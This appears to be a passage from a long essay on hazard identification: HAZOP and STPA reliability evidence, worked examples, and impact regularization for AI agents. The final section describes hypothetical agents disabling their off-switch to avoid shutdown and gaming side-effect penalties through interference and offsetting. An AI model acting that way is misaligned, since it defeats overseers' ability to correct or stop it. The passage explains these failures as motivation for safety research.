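The hazards a study finds depend partly on who carries it out. Suokas tested this by having analysts study the same object independently and in parallel. He measured reliability as the number of hazards one team found divided by the number all the teams found together. Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP teams reached 100% agreement on hazards in only one of three experiments. When Suokas also counted deviations and lasting conditions that made accidents more likely, agreement fell as low as 50%. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest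 hazards.

Suokas traced many of the omissions to the way the search works. A HAZOP is more like a heuristic than an algorithm such as long division, which produces the same answer for everyone. Teams use the same guide words, such as REVERSE, but their answers depend on who takes part.

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual chance to repeat the comparison outside a laboratory, because the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to develop competing designs for the same vehicle-mounted equipment. Both contractors worked from the same requirements under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and past experience. They spent 344 and 350 hours on the related safety tasks. An independent auditor matched their hazard lists halfway through the project, and a second auditor matched them at the end without having seen the first result.

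At the midpoint, one contractor had identified 45 hazards and the other 33, excluding those from some optional features that the ministry later dropped. Only 22 hazards were on both lists. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards.

Two overlapping lists also allow an estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, tag them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. If the lists have $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards with $N_{12}$ in common, the estimated total is

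$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}} = \frac{45 \times 33}{22} = 67.5.$$

The two contractors had found 56 different hazards, so about a dozen more remained that neither had found. By the end, one had found 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then 46.9, compared with the 46 they had found between them, and each contractor had found about 86% of the estimated total.

That is a large improvement, but the final estimate is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, and this overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. A hazard that both HAZOP and the usual checklists lead people to overlook would be on neither list, and the estimate would not account for it. The total also fell from 56 to 46 between the two counts, which suggests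 that some of the gain came from contractors and auditors merging entries. The midpoint result is more informative because it shows how much two qualified teams can differ when they examine nearly the same thing.

### A thousand incidents

Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, coded 1,000 major incidents from several decades by cause and by which responsibility had failed, and marked those in which a HAZOP was absent or unsatisfactory.

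| Period | Incidents with an absent or unsatisfactory HAZOP |
|---|---|
| 1940–1969 | 60% |
| 1970–1979 | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 37% |
| 1990–1999 | 33% |
| 2000–2005 | 27% |

Duguid sees little decline in most of the other common problems, and some grew. Inadequate written procedures played a part in 34% of the incidents in the 1970s and 44% in the early 2000s, and the share involving flammable vapour in an enclosed space rose from 7% to 17%. He singles out only two problems as having clearly declined, one of which is poor HAZOPs.

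Since the 1970s, the share with an absent or unsatisfactory HAZOP has dropped from 40% to 15% in petroleum, but only from 45% to 43% in chemicals. Duguid concludes that HAZOP can work well and that chemical companies lag far behind refiners in using it. He also estimates that an adequate HAZOP would have found 70% of the design errors in his database.

Another possible reason for the difference is that refineries run similar processes on similar materials, so a refinery team can draw on much shared knowledge. Chemical companies make many different products, often in batches, and the dangerous reaction may be one that nobody has seen before. Runaway reactions were involved in 32% of Duguid's chemical incidents up to the 1980s and in 47% after 1990. T2 and Morton both had runaways. If HAZOP works less well where the physics is unfamiliar, the chemical industry's flat record may be due as much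 to the method's limits as to the industry's laziness.

All of these percentages depend on Duguid's own coding of the incidents, and no second coder checked how often another engineer would agree with him. Hardly any plant could have had a HAZOP before 1970, because Lawley had not yet published the method, so the figure of 60% for the early period must be Duguid's opinion about which incidents a HAZOP could have prevented. He warns that the first and last periods each contain less than half as many incidents as any decade between them, so the trend is least reliable at both ends. The table also shows shares of incidents rather than rates per plant, and a share can fall either because HAZOPs improved or because other kinds of accident became more common.

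### What teams leave out

Incident records and surveys of practice show largely the same gaps in hazard studies. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, list ten common omissions in process hazard analyses, the American umbrella term for HAZOP and similar methods. One is ruling out an accident because it would require two independent failures at once, which engineers call "double jeopardy". Miller and Lakhani argue that catastrophes rarely have a single initiating event, and the average of five issues per incident in Primatech's note supports this. They suggest assuming that the bad outcome has happened and asking how anyone would notice it and limit the damage. For example, a team that can't think why a compressor would shake itself apart may still decide to fit a vibration sensor.

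Many teams also stop too early, writing "potential overpressurization" as a consequence and going on to the next line. A vessel at 1.3 times its permitted pressure will probably survive with some damage, while one at 3.5 times is almost certain to burst. The team has identified a deviation in both cases, but a reader can't tell from the worksheet which one is serious. Taylor and colleagues had the same trouble with a condenser. They foresaw that the product might freeze and block it, but judged the problem minor. It happened more often than they expected because the warm water supply was sometimes cooler than they had assumed.

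Hazard studies also concentrate on normal operation. Duguid found that 45% of incidents happened when the plant was in some other condition, such as start-up or shutdown. In a survey by Rushton and colleagues, some offshore operators examined these conditions separately and others included them in the study of normal operation. Rushton and colleagues considered some of the procedures deficient. The Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* estimates that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up and shutdown. The institute is a consultancy that offers a remedy, so its estimate deserves some caution.

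The other weak area is human and organizational causes. According to Pasman and Rogers's *HAZOP*, engineers recognized early on that the method represents human error and organizational failure poorly, and many accidents have followed scenarios that no one thought of during the analysis. Suokas and Pyy likewise gave low scores for people and management.

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They attribute its difficulties partly to the quality of human imagination, both in thinking of a failure and in following it to its consequences. They conclude that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, and that only an approach that covers the plant, its people and its procedures as one system can provide it. Good evidence supports the conclusion about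 HAZOP and FMEA, but the claim that a system-wide study can be complete is more of a hope, because Ladkin's question applies to such a study as well.

### Bad studies or a weak method

Some evidence supports HAZOP's defenders when they argue that a missed hazard shows only that the study was done badly. Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, drew on investigations by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board and attributed undetected or unappreciated hazards to "failing to apply or continued misapplication" of the methods. Only about 40% of the 68 incidents in Primatech's note happened in processes covered by the federal safety rule, so the law may not have required a hazard analysis for many of the others.

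Taylor and colleagues also have evidence that a HAZOP finds more when people use the method better. Before studying the distillation unit, they had done a HAZOP on an earlier plant design with some of the same equipment. For the second study, they printed a list of common causes on the worksheet. On the vessels that the two designs shared, the team recorded 9 possible disturbances in the first study and 19 in the second. The team had also learned from the first study, so the list doesn't account for the whole increase.

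But a careful team can miss things too. Taylor and colleagues distinguish omissions caused by poor application from those that a method systematically excludes. The valve left open from the previous step is the second kind, because a HAZOP based on drawings alone gives the team no reason to ask about it. Suokas and Pyy expected teams to miss nearly half the causes even if they applied the methods to the whole plant. Blaming poor application also explains little if people can do it after every accident. Duguid's category of "unsatisfactory" HAZOPs carries this risk, since the easiest evidence that a study was unsatisfactory is the accident itself.

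A fairer test is whether the method, with the documents it calls for, would have led a competent team to consider the hazard. By that standard, Morton's assessments were poorly done, but even a good HAZOP would not have found T2's unknown reaction without laboratory tests.

Even when a team is at fault, a buyer of hazard studies can't assume that the next team won't make the same mistake. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, analysed how people can fail when carrying out a hazard study. He counted 25 steps, many of which a team repeats hundreds or thousands of times, and the most common failure was a wrong diagnosis. A team that makes 1,000 such judgments and gets 1% of them wrong has made ten mistakes, any of which could hide a hazard. Rushton and colleagues note that a HAZOP partly protects against this because it usually gives the team several chances to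 discover the same accident, once at its cause and again at its consequences. They add that the repetition bores people, who then propose fewer ideas.

This evidence supports a modest form of the first premise. Teams find some unexpected interactions before a plant starts up, but they also miss many. Nobody has measured what share of these interactions teams find, because all of these counts also include broken parts and simple slips.

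Repeating a study can correct a team's slips. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* supposes, for the sake of argument, that each study identifies 95% of the hazardous events. A second, equally good study would then leave only 0.25% unidentified, if the two teams' omissions were unrelated. For the Danish unit, the omissions would have been closely related. A second HAZOP from the same drawings would most likely have missed the same valve hazards, because the drawings didn't show when the operators opened and closed the valves. The team found those hazards by switching to a method that starts from the operator's actions, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that no single method was adequate for a plant of this type.

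## Systems-theoretic process analysis and accidents without failures

The Danish team followed the operator's commands one at a time and so found most of the hazards its HAZOP had missed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which targets accidents in which nothing breaks, builds the whole study around commands. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed it since 2004, largely for systems that depend on software.

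### When every part works

A rough test for whether an accident came from an unexpected interaction is to imagine replacing every part with a flawless copy. If the accident would still happen, the cause is how the parts interact.

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 came in to land at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had received a warning of wind shear, so they flew faster than usual and banked slightly into the crosswind they expected. But the wind had shifted and was blowing from behind. The right wheels touched down far along the runway, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later. During those seconds, the aircraft's computers locked the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

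The computers released the reversers only when the landing gear on each side carried at least 6.3 tonnes. They released the spoilers, wing panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels, when that condition was met or the wheels were turning at 72 knots. The rule was meant to keep the reversers from opening in flight, which can bring down an airliner. But the aircraft was leaning to the right, so its left gear carried no load, and the wheels on the ground slid over a film of water instead of spinning. The sensors gave correct readings and the software followed its specification, but the specification didn't allow for a tilted landing on a very wet runway.

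The Polish investigators ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes and treated the braking logic as a limit on what the crew could do. That ranking is debatable, since the crew had responded to the warning they were given. Either way, more reliable sensors would not have helped. Thomas (2018) uses the accident in his STPA teaching slides to explain why engineers who check each part separately can miss this kind of flaw.

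An accident can also involve both a component failure and an unsafe interaction. According to Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, a Learjet 60 crashed in South Carolina in 2008, killing four people, after sensor damage led its computer to ignore the pilots' commands for reverse thrust. An intact sensor would have prevented the accident, and a rule that handled sensor damage better might have prevented it too.

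### Perrow's argument and Leveson's reply

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will keep having accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies have complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways the operators can't see or don't expect. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and leaves no slack in which to stop it. Perrow put nuclear power stations, chemical plants and aircraft in this group. Sooner or later, small faults in these systems combine faster than anyone can understand them. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

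Perrow was describing accidents in which several small failures combine. Leveson's category is wider because it also includes accidents like the one at Warsaw, in which no component failed.

She replies that safety is a control problem. Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google summarize her theory in a 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Safety is a property of the whole system, so a spoiler panel is safe or unsafe only in a particular aircraft, under a particular rule for controlling the panel. Accidents happen when nothing adequately controls the interactions between parts. Engineers can therefore state a constraint, such as "the aircraft must be able to brake once its wheels are on the runway", and look for ways the system could fail to enforce it, without predicting every chain of events. They can also simplify the design or add slack, so complexity and tight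 coupling need not be permanent.

Perrow and Leveson both think that making each component more reliable is not enough to prevent accidents. They differ on whether people can work out in advance how a complex system might lose control. Perrow's view is hard to test because he expects such accidents to be rare. Leveson's approach narrows the search for ways to lose control, but it depends on a model that people have drawn. If nobody knows that two units share a water main, the main will be missing from the model, and the analysis will probably miss any accident that involves it.

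### What the controller knows

A controller is whatever gives commands, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a program. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four conditions for control, which Leveson took from the cybernetician W. R. Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it, which STPA calls the process model. A thermostat's process model may be a single number, the current temperature. A pilot's includes the aircraft's speed and height, and which automatic systems are on.

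A controller that otherwise works perfectly can issue an unsafe command if its process model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed while landing under rocket power. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent. The touchdown sensors registered the vibration, and the computer's process model changed from "in the air" to "on the ground". The computer then switched off the thrusters, which is the right command for a lander on the ground, and the lander fell.

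*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives an example from Google Maps, which receives lists of closed roads from outside organizations. A program compared each new list with the previous one and sent commands to close the roads that had been added and reopen the roads that had been removed. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the command to close it never takes effect. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no change and sends no command, and the map continues to show the street as open.

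In the program's process model, the map matched the last list. Klein and colleagues describe this as a case in which no component failed, which is not quite right, because something stopped the first command from taking effect. The more serious flaw was that the program had no way to detect this. The remedy was to give it feedback about which closures the map showed.

### The four steps, applied to a shared water main

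The reactor from the HAZOP example takes cooling water from the same main as a distillation column. The HAZOP team recorded that a valve stuck wide open on the reactor's line could deprive the column of water. Analysts using STPA can identify the same danger even when the valve works correctly. The numbers below are invented.

In the first step, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are injury to people and a release of toxic material. The hazards are the reactor exceeding its safe temperature and the column exceeding its safe pressure.

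In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and the feedback each controller receives. This one is small enough to show in a table.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor controller | Open or close the reactor's water valve | Reactor temperature |
| Column controller | Open or close the column's water valve | Column pressure |
| Operator | Start or stop a batch | Reactor temperature and column pressure |

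Nobody receives any information about the water main. A piping diagram would show the main itself, but it might not reveal this gap.

In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard when given or withheld in a particular context. It can take four forms, shown here for the command to open the reactor's water valve.

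| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves the valve shut while the reactor is heating up | Reactor too hot |
| Given | The controller opens the valve wide when the main cannot supply both units | Column pressure too high |
| Wrong time or order | The controller opens the valve after the reaction has begun to run away | Reactor too hot |
| Wrong duration | The controller stops holding the valve open before the reaction has finished | Reactor too hot |

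The context matters as much as the command. Opening the valve wide is harmless on most days and dangerous only when water is short.

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe looking for causes in the controller's own behaviour, its feedback, the path that carries its commands, and the process it controls. Looking in these places gives the following scenarios for the second row of the table.

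- The reactor is hot and the controller correctly opens the valve, but its process model contains only the reactor's temperature, so it takes no account of the column.
- The thermometer reads ten degrees too high, and the controller draws water the reactor doesn't need.
- The controller asks for a half-open valve, and a wiring fault opens it fully.
- Someone has shut down one of the main's pumps for maintenance, so an ordinary opening takes too much.

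Only the first scenario involves no fault or change in the equipment. How likely is it? Suppose the main can supply 50 cubic metres an hour. Water normally arrives at 25 °C and leaves at 45 °C, and at that temperature the reactor needs 20 cubic metres an hour and the column 25. Warmer water carries away less heat per litre. If it arrives at temperature $T_w$ and still leaves at 45 °C, the two units together need

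$$(20 + 25) \times \frac{45 - 25}{45 - T_w} = \frac{900}{45 - T_w}$$

cubic metres an hour. At 25 °C that is 45, which the main can supply. At 30 °C it is 60, which it can't. On a hot day, both controllers open their valves, as they should, and at least one unit still goes short.

The HAZOP team proposed limiting how much water the reactor's line could draw. On a hot day that would protect the column but leave the reactor short of water, and the reactor could run away. No setting of the two valves works, because the units need more water than the main can supply. The analysts therefore have to look one level up, at the operator's command to start a batch. The new constraint is that the operator must not start a batch unless the main can supply both units until it ends. The demand reaches 50 cubic metres an hour when $T_w$ is 27 °C, so the operator needs a thermometer on the main and a rule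 not to start above that temperature.

The analysts then apply the third step to the new rule. An operator could start a batch at 9:00 with the water at 26 °C, and it could warm to 30 °C by noon. So the rule has to use the highest temperature expected during the batch, with some margin, or the plant needs a second water supply. Before production begins, engineers can test the design by running both units at full heat with warm water. A good HAZOP team could have reached the same answer, but STPA makes it more likely because it has analysts ask when a normal command would be harmful.

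If ten yes-or-no conditions could matter to a command, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible contexts for it, and analysts have to judge which to examine. Turning an unsafe control action into scenarios is even harder. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for this step, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The structure can help reviewers spot a feedback path on the diagram that nobody considered, but not one that is missing from the diagram.

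### STPA against FMEA and fault trees

The fairest comparisons give different people the same system and documents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, did this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). The students had two hours of training in each method, then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

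| Method | Share of requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.443 | 116 minutes |

The students took longest with STPA, but they also produced the most requirements per minute with it, about 10% more than with FMEA. Their STPA requirements were more varied, covering 70% of the types the researchers distinguished, compared with 63% for FMEA and 40% for fault trees.

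Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define "recall" as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total found with all three. The average recalls for the three methods add up to exactly 1. If the groups had found any of the same requirements, and the researchers had counted each of these once in the total, the sum would be more than 1. Either the groups' lists never overlapped, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. Despite the name, then, recall here measures each method's share of the combined total. It doesn't measure what share of the real dangers any group found, or how many of the requirements were worth having.

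In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) counted the overlap between the two methods' results for a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had long experience of testing safety-critical systems, then applied FMEA using the same documents but without seeing Sulaman's results. The two analyses took about the same time.

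Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA and Beer found 21 with FMEA. They matched 13 of Beer's hazards to Sulaman's, so the study's text counts 9 as unique to STPA and 8 as unique to FMEA. But two of Sulaman's hazards each matched two of Beer's, so the 13 correspond to only 11 on the STPA list. Counting each matched hazard once gives 30 different hazards, of which 11 were found only with STPA, 8 only with FMEA and 11 with both.

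Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type, and a hazard could have more than one. Their percentages correspond to these counts.

| Type of hazard | STPA only | FMEA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |

STPA found five interaction hazards, and FMEA found three of them. Leveson would predict that STPA would find more, but the difference is only two hazards, and Sulaman, who had done the STPA analysis, was also the first to classify the hazards. Beer then reviewed the classification. The methods differed more clearly in the causes they identified. STPA's were more detailed and more often included delayed or missing signals. FMEA also ranked the hazards by risk, which STPA has no step for.

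The fish-counting formula used earlier for the two defence contractors gives a rough idea of what both analysts missed. With 22 hazards on one list, 19 on the other after merging the duplicates, and 11 in common, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38,$$

or eight more than they found between them. If STPA and FMEA tend to find different kinds of hazard, they overlap less than independent searches would, and 38 is too high. Even so, neither analyst found more than three quarters of the hazards known by the end.

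Neither study included HAZOP, which is better suited than FMEA to accidents in which no part fails. STPA's advantage over FMEA on interactions therefore doesn't show that it would have a similar advantage over HAZOP.

### Comparisons by people who know the method well

Other comparisons, several of which Sulaman and colleagues summarize, favour STPA much more strongly. Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft and reported finding every cause in the earlier fault tree analysis, as well as others, including flaws in software and in how engineers had put the system together. Fleming and colleagues applied it to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and listed 19 safety requirements that appeared in neither of the two official analyses.

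Leveson and Thomas co-authored both studies. Sulaman and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA were also made by people who had presented STPA or helped to develop it. This doesn't make the extra findings false, and the 19 missing requirements for an air traffic procedure are useful whoever found them. But in both studies the older analysis already existed. A second team using any method adds to the total time spent thinking about the system, and may be able to read the first team's work. A fair trial would also have a new HAZOP or fault tree team analyse the system again.

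In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas mention some comparisons in which an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing about it, and only STPA identified its cause. This is much better evidence than a longer list of findings, because it checks the findings against a real accident without hindsight. One or two such successes still don't give a rate. A reader would need to know how many accidents the analysts had a chance to find and how many false leads they recorded.

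The nuclear industry has compared a wider range of methods. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, examined six approaches to the hazards of digital control systems, including HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA. Its researchers compared the methods' strengths at a meeting recorded by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. No single method suited all the complexities of digital hazards, so the industry's research did not settle on STPA alone. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a process that combines STPA with fault trees. The combination makes sense because analysts can use STPA to find possible accidents they had not considered, then analyse them with fault trees.

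Regulators have also tried STPA themselves. According to a footnote in another NRC document, on possible uses of the method, the participants who knew other methods had already run into those methods' limitations. They can judge the alternatives, but they may also be more willing than most to welcome something new. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes a project with experts from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities. The experts came from outside, but Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

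Aviation has adopted STPA as an addition to its established methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents guidance for companies that already follow the usual safety assessment process for civil aircraft. The guidance describes STPA as a "supplemental lens". Adding STPA fits the evidence better than replacing existing methods with it, because in the one comparison with a full count of the overlap, more than a quarter of the hazards were found only with FMEA.

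### Google's pilot

Google first used STPA in 2020. In 2021 Falzone and Thomas published a pilot study of the reliability of Google's services, in which only two engineers did the analysis. Google says it began training its staff that year with a class of 40. By 2024 its engineers had analysed some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took weeks of an engineer's time and that together the analyses revealed hundreds of scenarios, which engineers could address before they caused outages.

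One of their examples is a program that adjusts quotas, the amounts of computing capacity that Google reserves for its internal services. If a service consistently used less than its quota, the program reduced the quota. This was unsafe whenever the new quota was smaller than the service needed. Engineers had put a lot of effort into the calculation that set the quota, but they understood less well how the program got its usage data, which several collectors gathered and a complicated procedure combined. If the usage figure was too low, the program would cut the quota, as it was designed to do.

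That happened in 2021. The program received a wrong figure for an important service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. It held the change for several weeks so that engineers could intervene, but they received no notice that a change was pending and so had no reason to act. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

This may not be evidence that STPA would have predicted the outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the scenario "quickly jumped out" during the analysis, but they do not say whether the analysts already knew what had happened, and the danger of low usage figures is easy to see once somebody has pointed it out. They add that STPA has anticipated similar problems in many other Google systems, which is stronger evidence if the engineers confirmed that those problems were real.

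Klein and colleagues say the road closure analysis took 26 hours of software engineers' time, and they estimate that dealing with the flaw after release would have taken months. They also say that STPA found more problems in systems that had already had incidents. All of these accounts come from engineers who promote the method inside Google. They report successes but do not say how many scenarios turned out to be harmless or how many later outages the studies had missed.

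Like HAZOP, STPA can fail because of how a team uses it, even when the team is capable. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project was not producing the results its sponsors expected. The auditors compared its work with the steps in a 2025 industry standard to help decide whether the project should continue, change course or pause.

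### More interactions, or different ones

There is fairly good evidence that STPA finds different hazards from FMEA, but weaker evidence that it finds more interaction hazards. The second claim is plausible because STPA asks analysts when a normal command would be harmful, which leads directly to accidents like the one at Warsaw. Most of the counts also support it. But the independent count covers one car system, where STPA found five interaction hazards and FMEA found three, and the larger claims come mainly from people who developed or teach STPA. None of these comparisons checks STPA's findings against a full set of later accidents, so none gives a completeness figure like the one Suokas and Pyy calculated for the older methods.

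Software companies could produce that figure more easily than chemical companies. A large online service has enough outages in a year to count, and its engineers write a report on each serious one. A company could finish an STPA study, put the list of scenarios away, and have people who had not worked on it compare the list with the causes of every outage in the following two years. They would have to count separately the outages that engineers prevented by acting on the study, or the comparison would leave out the method's best results. If a second group did a HAZOP on the same system at the start, the company would learn which method found more of the interactions that caused harm.

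## Impact regularization

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA each produce a list of hazards, which includes only those that somebody thought of. Impact regularization needs no such list because it penalizes the agent for changing its environment in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

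$$R(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for the task, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the penalty compares with the actual state $s_{t+1}$. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that difference reduces the agent's total reward. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight. Most of the research on these choices appeared between 2018 and 2021 and used small simulated worlds. More recent work on language-model agents has kept only some of these ideas.

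### Three baselines

Researchers have mainly used three baselines for measuring an agent's impact. Suppose the agent assigned to cut a company's storage bill started work on Monday morning, and it is now Wednesday afternoon.

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began, so it contains the files as they were on Monday morning.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began. It includes whatever the employees would have changed by Wednesday.
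- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. It includes the results of all the agent's earlier actions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

The starting-state baseline requires only a copy of Monday's records. The two inaction baselines describe events that did not happen, so the agent must predict them. Researchers can supply a perfect simulator for a toy world, but nobody has one for a company.

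### Relative reachability

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$\rho(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the probability that the agent ever arrives when it tries its best. A penalty of $1 - \rho(s_t; s'_t)$ has an obvious weakness. It reaches its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free.

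Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state in the set $S$ of possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

It measures how much less of the world the agent can still reach, compared with the baseline.

Take a robot that is either at its start or at its goal, and a vase that is either whole or broken. That makes four states. Nobody can mend the vase, and all other moves are reversible. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the deviation from the starting state is

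$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5.$$

Suppose the short route breaks the vase and earns a reward of 1, while a detour leaves the vase intact and earns 0.9. If the penalty applies once, at the end, the short route is worth $1 - 0.5\beta$, so the agent takes the detour only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.2.

If the robot is instead making an omelette, breaking an egg also removes two of the four states. The deviation is 0.5, the same as for the vase, so only the task reward distinguishes the two cases. If the omelette earns 1, the robot will make it as long as $\beta$ is below 2, so any weight between 0.2 and 2 protects the vase and permits the omelette. If the omelette earned less than 0.1, no weight would do both.

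Relative reachability also becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. With several vases in the room, each break halves the number of states the robot can still reach. The first break adds $0.5\beta$ to the penalty, the second $0.25\beta$ and the tenth about $0.001\beta$. If a robot's task requires a few irreversible changes, the penalty therefore does little to discourage the next one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most. That might help, but somebody would have to specify those states.

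The exact measure also takes a lot of computation, because it requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other. If an agent can keep or delete each of twenty files, there are about a million possible states and about a trillion pairs of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure deviation by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

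$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary rewards are unrelated to the task. The idea is that an agent that remains able to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably also remain able to achieve the goal its designer intended, once the designer notices that the reward is wrong and corrects it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later described this as a game in which a person tells the agent its true objective only after the agent has started to act.

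The four-state example shows why random goals can work. If each state gets a random score and the agent's goal is to end in the highest-scoring state, that state is equally likely to be any of the four. The vase is whole in two of them, so each random function has a 50% chance of registering the damage as a loss in what the agent can achieve. With five independent functions, the chance that at least one registers the damage is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. Turner and colleagues also found that five random functions were enough in their own small worlds.

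AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in what an agent will be able to achieve, because a penalty on losses alone does not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects someone to switch it off will be able to achieve more if it disables the switch. However, AUP also discourages the agent from making improvements that nobody asked for.

### Interference, offsetting and delayed effects

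A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to cause harm it otherwise would not. Researchers have found three main problems.

**Interference** comes from the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a conveyor belt that carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. The storage agent would similarly have a reason to stop employees from permanently deleting their own files.

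**Offsetting** comes from the inaction baseline. In one example, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. With this baseline, the storage agent might move the company to a cheaper plan, collect its reward, and then restore the expensive plan.

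The stepwise inaction baseline removes the reason for offsetting, because each action counts only once. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole right after the action, and by the time it falls, the baseline already includes the fall. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which forecasts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more. The agent compares this with a forecast in which it does nothing from the start.

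Rollouts don't solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With the inaction baseline, it would close the door.

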